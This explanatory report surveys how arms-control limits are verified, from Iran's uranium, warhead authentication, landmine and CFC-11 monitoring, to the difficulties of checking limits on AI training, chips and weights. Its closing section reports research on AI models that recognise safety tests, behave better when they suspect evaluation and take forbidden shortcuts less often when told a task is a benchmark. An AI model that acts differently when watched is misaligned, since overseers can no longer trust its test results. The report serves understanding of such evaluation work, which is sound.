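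Iran and the Western powers disagree about why the inspections stopped. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access "materially impossible" after the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

At the agency's board in September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry blamed its refusal on American and Israeli aggression.

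Both sides have a point. Inspectors could physically enter at least some of the sites. But the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and they could use an inspector's report on where the uranium is now to choose what to bomb next. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between access and safety in Iraq, and a better detector would not resolve it.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any penalty. Iran's president has said he would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The IAEA (2026) had warned in February that the longer it cannot check the stock, the greater the risk that it will never be able to give assurance about it.

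### Reconstructing past production

North Korea and South Africa had made enough material for a few bombs at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union made enough for tens of thousands, much of it in reactors that closed decades ago. In 1993 the American physicist Steve Fetter described ways to use what remains of such plants to estimate their past output, an approach he called nuclear archaeology.

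The best-developed method uses graphite. Many plutonium reactors contain large blocks of it to slow the neutrons down, and the graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons gradually change some isotopes of these elements into others. The same supply of neutrons makes plutonium in the fuel. Operators replace the fuel regularly but usually leave the graphite in place for the reactor's whole life, so its isotopes reflect everything the reactor has done. For an isotope that neutrons only destroy

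fraction left = e^(−σΦ)

where *σ* measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons and *Φ* is the total number that have passed through each square centimetre. If 80% of the isotope is left after a reactor has made a certain amount of plutonium, about 64% will be left after it has made twice as much. The dose varies across a real reactor, so scientists drill samples from many places and use a computer model to fill in the rest. Tests on a British power reactor at Trawsfynydd, in Wales, suggested that the method can estimate lifetime output to within a few per cent.

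Checking a reactor's graphite for signs of undeclared work requires the owner's permission and an intact reactor. Reactors without graphite are harder to check because scientists have to use metal parts that may have been replaced, and enrichment plants are harder still.

In a large arsenal, an accounting error of even a few per cent can represent enough plutonium for many bombs. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired since 1944, a total of 111.4 tonnes. After allowing for known uses and losses, the recorded and measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The gap doesn't imply theft, because early operators estimated what their reactors produced, some plutonium stuck to pipes, and some went out with the waste. The department had access to all its own records and buildings,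 so a foreign inspector would be unlikely to produce a more accurate account.

The Soviet statement of 1955 that hidden stocks were beyond the reach of control therefore still holds for the largest arsenals, but it is much less true of small ones. In a programme that made 50 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 2.5% is little more than a kilogram, which is too little for a bomb. An error of 2.5% in the American total is 2.8 tonnes. This uncertainty would matter most under a complete ban.

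### Proving that an object is a warhead

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle 500 warheads each. An inspector shown 500 sealed containers has to know they hold real warheads, because a government could hand over fakes and keep the originals. New START avoided this problem by counting objects on missiles that were ready to fire. The detector American scientists put on the *Slava* in 1989 could recognise a warhead, but detailed radiation measurements can also reveal the amount and arrangement of its plutonium.

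Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, describe two kinds of fake warhead. One has the right shape but is made of cheaper material, such as plutonium from a power reactor. The other is made of the right material but in a useless shape, such as rough slabs. A good test must detect both kinds, pass every real warhead and reveal nothing else about the object tested.

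The oldest approach is an *information barrier*. A detector inside a closed box measures the object, a computer compares the results with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a light on the outside shows green or red. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use.

Both sides have trouble trusting the box. The host worries that it might store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch might turn the light green. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone can ever prove satisfactorily that such electronics have no secret functions. The agreed values are also hard to set, because precise values may reveal something about the design, while loose ones may let a slab of plutonium pass.

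A second approach compares each object with a *template*, a warhead that both sides accept as real. On an unannounced visit, inspectors might choose a missile at random and take a warhead from it, assuming that no government keeps fakes on missiles it may need to fire. Both sides would then have to guard the template for as long as they used it, because a false template would make every later comparison worthless.

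### The zero-knowledge method

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Imagine a host has two closed bags and says they contain the same number of beans. Each holds 30, but the host wants to keep that number secret. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 70 beans in each of two jars. The inspector decides which bag to empty into which jar, then counts the beans in each jar. Both jars contain 100, the total the host and inspector had agreed in advance, so the inspector learns that the bags matched but not how many beans they held. If one bag had held only 25, the host could have put 75 in one jar, but there would have been an even chance that the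 inspector emptied the wrong bag into it. Over five rounds, the host's chance of going undetected would be one in 32.

For a warhead, neutrons take the place of the beans. A beam passes through the object into a set of detectors, and fewer neutrons arrive behind the thicker or denser parts. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they need no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Beforehand, the host exposes each detector to just enough neutrons to make up for those the warhead will block. If the object matches the template, every detector ends up with the same agreed number of bubbles, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

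If the host prepares the detectors accurately, random variation in the final count reveals nothing about an object's design, because it depends only on the agreed total. The inspector chooses which detectors go with which object, so the host cannot be sure of pairing a fake with the detectors prepared for it. A host who cheats also risks exposing secrets, because a mismatch between object and detectors leaves a partial image.

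Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the odds. If there are *n* objects including the template, and a mismatched object passes a single test with probability *β*, a host who presents fakes escapes with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a *β* of 0.1, this is 19%. If repeated tests were independent, three rounds would reduce it below 1%.

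They then tried the method on five arrangements of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, one of which matched the template. They fired neutrons at each arrangement from one direction and at one energy, and counted the bubbles in seven detectors. After ten exposures, the expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector, with a random variation of about 35, or 3%. The matching arrangement passed without revealing its pattern, and the method could detect arrangements that differed significantly from the template.

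The experiment used no plutonium or uranium. Vavrek and colleagues point out that fast neutrons alone cannot tell some isotopes apart, so a well-chosen substitute might pass the test. Adding neutrons of other energies could help. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations that used much slower neutrons to compare fissionable objects, such as hollow spheres, also without revealing much about them.

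Vavrek and colleagues tested another answer. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at its own sharply defined energies and then gives them off again. They sent a beam through a test object and on to a foil whose exact make-up only the host would know, and they measured only the rays from the foil. An object that contained uranium removed some of the rays that would have made the uranium in the foil glow. Without knowing the foil, an inspector could not work out how much uranium was in the object, but could see whether two objects had the same effect. The comparison divides the difference between the two signals by its uncertainty:

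ν = (candidate − template) ÷ √(candidate error² + template error²)

If the template gave 100 ± 3 and the candidate 115 ± 4, *ν* would be 3, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The genuine test objects were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the fakes, lead of almost the same weight per unit area replaced some or all of the uranium, and the measurements could tell the fakes from the genuine objects. However, the method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the encoded signals rather than only a yes or no.

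Philippe and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge comparisons could also protect DNA evidence, and other researchers hope for similarly private checks on AI chips. For warheads, the published experiments used stand-ins, and no treaty has yet used any of these methods to confirm that a warhead is real. Real warheads of the same type also differ slightly, so a test sensitive enough to catch a good fake may reject some real ones or reveal how they differ. Even a perfect test would apply only to the warheads a government chose to present, and would not show how many others were in storage.

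## 1997 to 2026: Landmines and ozone-destroying gases monitored by outsiders

Antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, are easier to hide than nuclear warheads. A government can hide mines in a shed, while hiding warheads takes guards, special buildings and the industry to make them. Many mines are mostly plastic and fit in one hand, and the simplest cost a few dollars. More than 50 countries had made them at some point. An inspector who found none in an army's depots could not be sure there were none in a nearby barn, and a mine in the ground does not show who buried it.

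Some mines are also ambiguous because their legality depends on how they are set off. The Russian MOB mine, which sprays fragments in one direction, is legal under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but illegal if a tripwire does.

The campaign to ban landmines began with people who had treated the victims. In October 1992, six aid, medical, veterans' and human rights groups founded an international campaign. Four years later, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the usual UN bodies, where a single objector could have blocked it. At a meeting near Bonn in April 1997, some delegations wanted inspections. Others replied that the treaty's purpose was humanitarian and that a clear ban mattered more than a way to catch every violator. The negotiators left inspectors out of the treaty, which 122 countries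 signed in December.

In 1972 governments had banned biological weapons without arranging inspections because they thought a cheat would gain little, and the same reasoning applied to mines. But mines differ from microbes in a way that helped the campaigners, since a secret stock of mines injures nobody until soldiers lay them, and then the victims are hard to hide for long.

Members must stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years, clear their minefields within ten, and report on these steps every year. A member that suspects another of breaking these rules can ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and a majority of members can vote to send a fact-finding team.

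### How Landmine Monitor works

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines did not want to rely on governments' own reports, so in June 1998 it set up Landmine Monitor to check them. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the 27th annual edition, describes the project as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". More than a dozen researchers, with help from local campaigners, cover over 30 countries. They work mainly from public information and stay out of war zones.

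The researchers compare what a government declares with other evidence they can find. In April 2025 Ukraine, a member, declared that it did not produce antipersonnel mines. They found posts by Ukrainian groups raising money to 3D-print 10,000 mines for drones to drop. In India, which is not a member, they found tenders for mine components in the government's online procurement records. In South Korea a partner group files freedom of information requests. For years the defence ministry answered that no company was making mines, but in 2025 it did not reply. Factory markings on mines in Ukraine showed that Russia had made some of them as recently as 2021.

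Casualty records are the other main source. They come from hospitals, mine clearance teams, news reports and official databases, and they arrive late. In June 2026 Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026), as the project is now called, published a preliminary count of 745 people killed or injured in Myanmar in 2025. By November the figure was 1,891.

These methods are much better at showing that someone is laying mines than at showing who. In July 2025 mines injured several Thai soldiers on the border with Cambodia. Both countries are members of the treaty, and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines and formally asked for an explanation. Cambodia said the mines were old and on its own side of the border. A specialist based in Britain who looked at photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. The Monitor's next edition still attributed the mines to "unconfirmed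 actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Stockpiles are even harder to monitor. Members have reported destroying more than 55 million mines, but nobody has searched their territory for others. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010, and the public knows that both still have stocks because they admit it.

### Stigma or disuse

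About 40 countries have stopped making antipersonnel mines, including Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, none of which joined the treaty. The Monitor lists 12 remaining producers and thinks only four of them, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, are active. Campaigners attribute the decline to the stigma the treaty attached to the mines, but armies may simply have lost interest in them.

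In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that mines did little against armoured units, that minefields had to be watched day and night, and that he had more effective weapons. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that his forces had no current need to leave the treaty. Finland's military said in 2022 that it did not see the mines as a critical capability. If these officers were right, their countries gave up little by obeying the ban.

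Disuse cannot be the whole explanation, though, because armies at war still want mines. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the Monitor began reporting. Ukraine is the hardest test of the treaty because it is a member fighting off an invasion by a stronger neighbour. Growing evidence indicates that its forces have laid mines too, though outsiders do not know how many.

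Ukraine's behaviour also shows that the stigma has some effect. Its government said it was investigating the use of mines, and has not defended it as an ordinary military choice. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Cambodia denied the charge against it. A government that denies using mines accepts that using them is shameful, but it also has a reason to hide the evidence.

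Votes at the United Nations are weaker evidence. Support for the General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the treaty rose from 142 countries in 1997 to 173 in 2024. The 173 included all five countries that announced their withdrawal a few months later.

The norm probably had the most effect where mines had limited military value, because it gave governments a reason to scrap old stocks and close factories they might otherwise have kept out of habit. It has done less to restrain armies that believe they need mines or armed groups that build their own. Homemade mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties recorded in 2024, more than any other type of device.

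### The withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister followed two weeks later. Withdrawal takes six months, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

Estonia's commander had advised parliament only three months before the joint statement. The ministers wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice", and perhaps also to show Moscow and their own voters that they would rule nothing out. They did not say that mines had become indispensable. Finland has since gone further. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the country was moving to restart production and planned to make a million mines, about as many as it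 had destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012.

Five countries have left the treaty and three have joined (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga), leaving it with 162 parties. None of the five said it left because other members were secretly cheating. Russia had never joined, and everyone knew it was using mines. Better monitoring would therefore not have kept the five in the treaty.

It is too early to see the effect of the withdrawals in the casualty figures. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to the 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That was 650 more than in 2024, but casualties in Syria alone rose by 587, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government and set off mines and unexploded shells left from the war. In Myanmar, where both sides are still laying mines, casualties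 fell slightly. Explosives can kill or injure people decades after soldiers leave them, so a yearly casualty total is a poor measure of how many mines armies laid that year.

### A banned gas that stopped falling

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also has no permanent team of inspectors. Governments report how much of each banned gas they produce. One of these gases, CFC-11, was used mainly to make insulating foam. Its production peaked at about 350 kilotonnes a year in the 1980s and was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. Governments have since reported producing less than half a kilotonne a year.

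Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measure CFC-11 at 12 remote sites around the world. Foam in old buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as the foam runs out, so the amount in the air should fall faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

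They could turn this into an estimate of emissions because CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, mostly high in the atmosphere where sunlight is strongest. In simplified form

emissions = (amount in the air ÷ lifetime) − yearly fall in the amount

From 2002 to 2012 the air held an average of roughly 6,000 kilotonnes. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, about 104 kilotonnes would break down each year. The total fell by only about 50 kilotonnes a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 54. For 2014 to 2016, the same method, applied in more detail, gave emissions of 67 kilotonnes a year, an increase of 13, give or take 5.

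The calculation assumes that winds carry CFC-11 at a steady pace up to where it breaks down. If the winds slow, the gas lasts longer and its concentration falls more slowly, even if nobody is making more of it. Montzka and colleagues ran global models with the real weather of those years. They found that changing winds explained part of the slowdown, and that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their first estimate. But the models could not reproduce the measurements when emissions were held constant.

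Two other observations pointed to a new source. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern hemisphere grew by 50%. From 2013, plumes of industrial chemicals reaching Hawaii from East Asia also carried extra CFC-11, unlike similar plumes in earlier years.

The main innocent explanation was that the extra CFC-11 was leaking from old foam. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet on the study, calculates that the yearly leakage rate would have had to double within a decade, from 3.5% to 7% of all the CFC-11 still in use or in landfill. Demolishing buildings might raise the rate a little, but gradually, and first in the rich countries that had used the most foam, so someone was almost certainly making the gas again.

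### Tracing it to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country was responsible. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and an international team used stations at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island. The CFC-11 readings spiked when the wind blew from certain directions, and Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed nothing similar.

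The team used weather records to simulate how air had travelled to each station. This tells them how much a given emission in each region should raise the reading at a given hour:

rise at the station = sum over regions of (emissions × sensitivity)

Suppose the wind one day has crossed only one province and, according to the model, each 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there would add 2 units to the reading. A spike of 14 units then implies emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year. In practice, the air crosses several provinces, so the scientists need thousands of readings under different winds to separate one source from another.

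The team concluded that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (give or take 3,000) more of the gas per year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The extra gas came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, an article by team members in Dialogue Earth. An error in the simulated winds could shift the estimated location somewhat, but is very unlikely to put it in the wrong country.

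This explained between 40% and 60% of the worldwide increase. Nobody found the source of the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station downwind. The estimate also covers only gas that escaped. Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so the factories must have made considerably more than the estimate shows.

The air measurements could not identify individual factories. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, and the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) reports that the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before the rise. Worldwide emissions had also returned to about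 their 2008 to 2012 average, and Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* attributes roughly 60% of that fall to eastern China. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists, said the treaty's members were extending air measurements to more regions, according to the University of Bristol.

### Why the gas was easier to police

Outsiders could detect CFC-11 without anyone's permission because it drifted to Korea and Hawaii, as debris from the first Soviet bomb had drifted over the Pacific in 1949. Landmines are harder to monitor because they stay where soldiers put them, often in places too dangerous for researchers to visit. Evidence of them depends on someone seeing, photographing or stepping on one, and on other people believing the witness.

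The gas was also easier to interpret than the mines. CFC-11 has no natural source, and emissions from its one large legal source, old foam, change slowly and predictably. The foam was still leaking several times as much as illegal production, so scientists could recognise the new source only because they had decades of steady measurements. A mine on the Thai border, by contrast, might be a new violation or left over from an old war, and the two governments each had a reason to prefer one explanation.

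The two governments also responded differently. The illegal foam makers were companies breaking Chinese law to save money, and Beijing lost little by closing them down. Finland's government believed its security was at stake, and foreign disapproval did not change its mind.

Both kinds of monitoring also have trouble detecting gas and mines in storage. Evidence of the rise in CFC-11 emissions was published more than five years after the rise began, and gas sealed in good foam may not reach a station for decades. Stored mines injure nobody, so the Monitor may not learn of them until an army lays them.

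## 2013 to 2026: Why limits on AI have been called uncheckable

People doubt that anyone could check a limit on AI partly because a data centre releases nothing that would show outsiders what its computers are doing. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves no trace in the air like the CFC-11 that drifted to Korea and Hawaii.

AI companies make a model in a *training run*, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in arithmetic operations. The run produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. A limit could apply to the training run, the weights or what people do with the model afterwards, and critics have called all three kinds of limit uncheckable.

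### Weapons that look the same

The dispute began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In April 2013, human rights groups launched a campaign to ban them, and in 2014 governments began discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that a ban would not work, partly because armies would automate their weapons in small steps, with no obvious place to stop.

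Autonomy is also mostly software. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. Both may carry the same cameras, and an outsider cannot see what the computer does with the pictures. A government could let inspectors read the software and then install a different version after they left, far faster than it could build a missile. Two of the five obstacles apply here: the forbidden weapon looks like a permitted one, and the access needed to tell them apart could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

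Russia and Ukraine have both used radio-controlled drones with software that guides them to their targets if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Someone watching a drone fly past cannot tell whether it has this software.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

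One reply is to limit something visible instead. Governments that fear swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. This would make checking much easier, but armies would also have to give up human-piloted drones, which they now rely on heavily. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules on behaviour, such as how an unmanned warship acts near other ships, because other navies can watch for violations, though outsiders could not watch how a country uses AI in its nuclear command system.

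In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another answer, in which armies would keep sealed electronic records of each attack so that investigators could later check that a person had ordered it. Investigators would not need to inspect the weapon's software, but they would depend on governments to hand over honest records of their own wars.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They considered chips that would show which model a weapon was running or prevent it from running any other. Nobody yet makes reliable chips of this kind, and the strictest version would stop an army from updating its own weapons. They also considered letting inspectors confirm that a weapon's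 computer has no control over the trigger. A distant computer could still send the order to fire, but the weapon would then need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

Any secret enrichment plant that inspectors found in Iraq was itself a violation, but finding a building full of AI chips proves much less, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is closer to a general-purpose technology like electricity than to nuclear weapons, and that it has no scarce ingredient like plutonium for governments to control. Chips come closest to such an ingredient, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of the most advanced ones into China despite American export controls.

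This is the second obstacle, a trace that looks innocent. Harack and colleagues note that someone with good data on how a data centre uses its hardware would still struggle to classify the work reliably, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. An inspector who wanted to be sure would have to examine code and data that a company or an army has good reason to protect, which is the fourth obstacle.

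A government also has trouble proving that it has no secret team working on a forbidden AI ability, because it can't demonstrate this the way it can demonstrate an ability it has.

The main reply is that chips, unlike ideas, are countable. Every chip whose work a government can account for is one fewer for a secret project. Suppose a country has a million chips and satisfies inspectors about 95% of them. That leaves 50,000. A leading chip of 2023 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the remainder could do

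50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, they would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2025 California law regulates AI developers. If inspectors could account for 99.5% of the chips, the remaining 5,000 would take about 19 months. Counting chips can therefore greatly slow a secret run, but only if the count is nearly complete.

A secret chip factory would make the count of chips too low. Building one would be hard today, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, since Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up.

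Their argument is mainly about stopping AI from spreading to countries and companies that do not have it. It is a weaker objection to an agreement among the few governments that already have most of the chips and want to know how the others are using them. For such an agreement, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious work, mostly on checks of how the chips are used.

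### Limits that weaken as algorithms improve

A limit on training has to state an amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, because inspectors cannot measure a model's future abilities directly. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In 2020 OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012. Lamberth and Scharre cite a later estimate of nine months for the same task.

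For language models, the best-known estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which in 2024 put the halving time at about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If *C* is the compute that an ability takes today and *h* is the halving time, then after *t* months it takes

C × 2^(−t/h)

An ability that now needs 10²⁶ operations (25,000 of the 2023 chips running for 116 days) would need much less computation three years from now.

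| Halving time | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed for 116 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 4,200 |
| 9 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1,600 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | about 1,100 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | about 170 |

Chips improve as well. Lamberth and Scharre give a doubling time of two and a half years for hardware, at which rate about 480 new chips could do the work of the 1,100. By then, a government that kept the limit at 10²⁶ would be watching for a run more than twenty times as large as the one it was worried about. The first obstacle to checking a limit is therefore that a forbidden run leaves less evidence than it once did.

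The halving times come from past data, and the Epoch estimate covers only 2012 to 2023. Researchers at MIT led by Hans Gundlach argued in November 2025 that most of the measured gain came from a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. If they are right, someone with a small hidden cluster has benefited much less than the table suggests.

Governments could lower the limit every year or two, much as members of the chemical weapons treaty updated their lists in 2019 to add Novichok agents. But a lower limit would cover more organisations. Few can assemble 25,000 advanced chips, while many companies and some universities can assemble 1,100, and inspectors would have to distinguish all their ordinary work from a violation.

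Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If governments want to stop anyone from building a model more capable than today's best, the first violator would probably still need a very large training run. Developers of the largest models doubled their training compute about every ten months between 2010 and 2022, even as their algorithms improved. But if governments want to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as expert help with biological weapons, the compute needed will keep falling until monitors can no longer detect it.

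### Training spread across many sites

Satellites can find a data centre that draws as much power as a city. They would be less useful if a developer could split training among many ordinary buildings. In late 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that lets separate groups of chips train a model while exchanging results only occasionally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the following year that decentralised training could change a great deal about AI policy. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency, though they call this assumption pessimistic.

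The main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Exchanging results less often saves most of this time, but the copies of the model on separate groups of chips then diverge, and the model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

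Volunteers and small companies have nevertheless trained useful models over the internet. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread over three continents. A larger project, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026. It had 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

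6 × weights × tokens = 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about eight times the figure for Prime Intellect's model, but still only about 1/200 of 10²⁶.

The big companies have spread much larger runs over several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centres at once, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with its own fibre-optic network. Neither company was trying to hide its work, and a dedicated cable between two huge buildings would be a poor way to do so. So there is good evidence that developers can spread training out, but much less that they can hide a leading model by doing so.

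Spreading a training run across many sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and each new site adds staff, deliveries and electricity bills. If monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each of 20 sites, and those chances are independent, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least one. Harack and colleagues respond by designing their checks to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This might work in countries that accept inspection, but in a country that refuses, the claim depends on the third obstacle as well as the first.

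### Copied weights

Control is weakest once training is finished. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta tried in 2023 to restrict its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. They add that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so people who could never train a model may still be able to use one.

Companies also release weights on purpose. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a powerful reasoning model. That August, OpenAI published two models that anyone can download, the larger of which runs on a single high-end chip. Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available, which makes the spread of these models harder to prevent.

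The accounting that inspectors use for plutonium offers little help here, because copying a model's weights removes nothing from the owner's stock. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable one-terabyte drive. A government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors, but Harack and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody had kept a copy. The first obstacle therefore applies more fully to AI than to most weapons.

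A rival may not need the file. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and training their own models on those answers.

Lamberth and Scharre reply that governments should act earlier, by controlling who can train the most capable models, and should consider export controls on the finished ones. A limit on compute can still help after a leak. Newer models often do much more calculation before they answer, so a thief with a few chips could not run thousands of copies at once. That helps if the danger comes from AI working on a large scale, but not if one copy answering one person's questions is dangerous enough. Nobody has shown how to recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the claim that control is lost seems right for those models.

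### Good behaviour in a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. AI developers worry that a model could similarly behave better during tests, without anyone programming it to. Before release, they test whether a model will deceive users, break rules or help with a crime. If the model can recognise the test, good results may be a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards.

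In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from a laboratory called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

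The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before companies release them, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the result in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

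The 96% figure measures how often the possibility came up, not how often it changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's investigators looked for effects on behavior by examining the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. They connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

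A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

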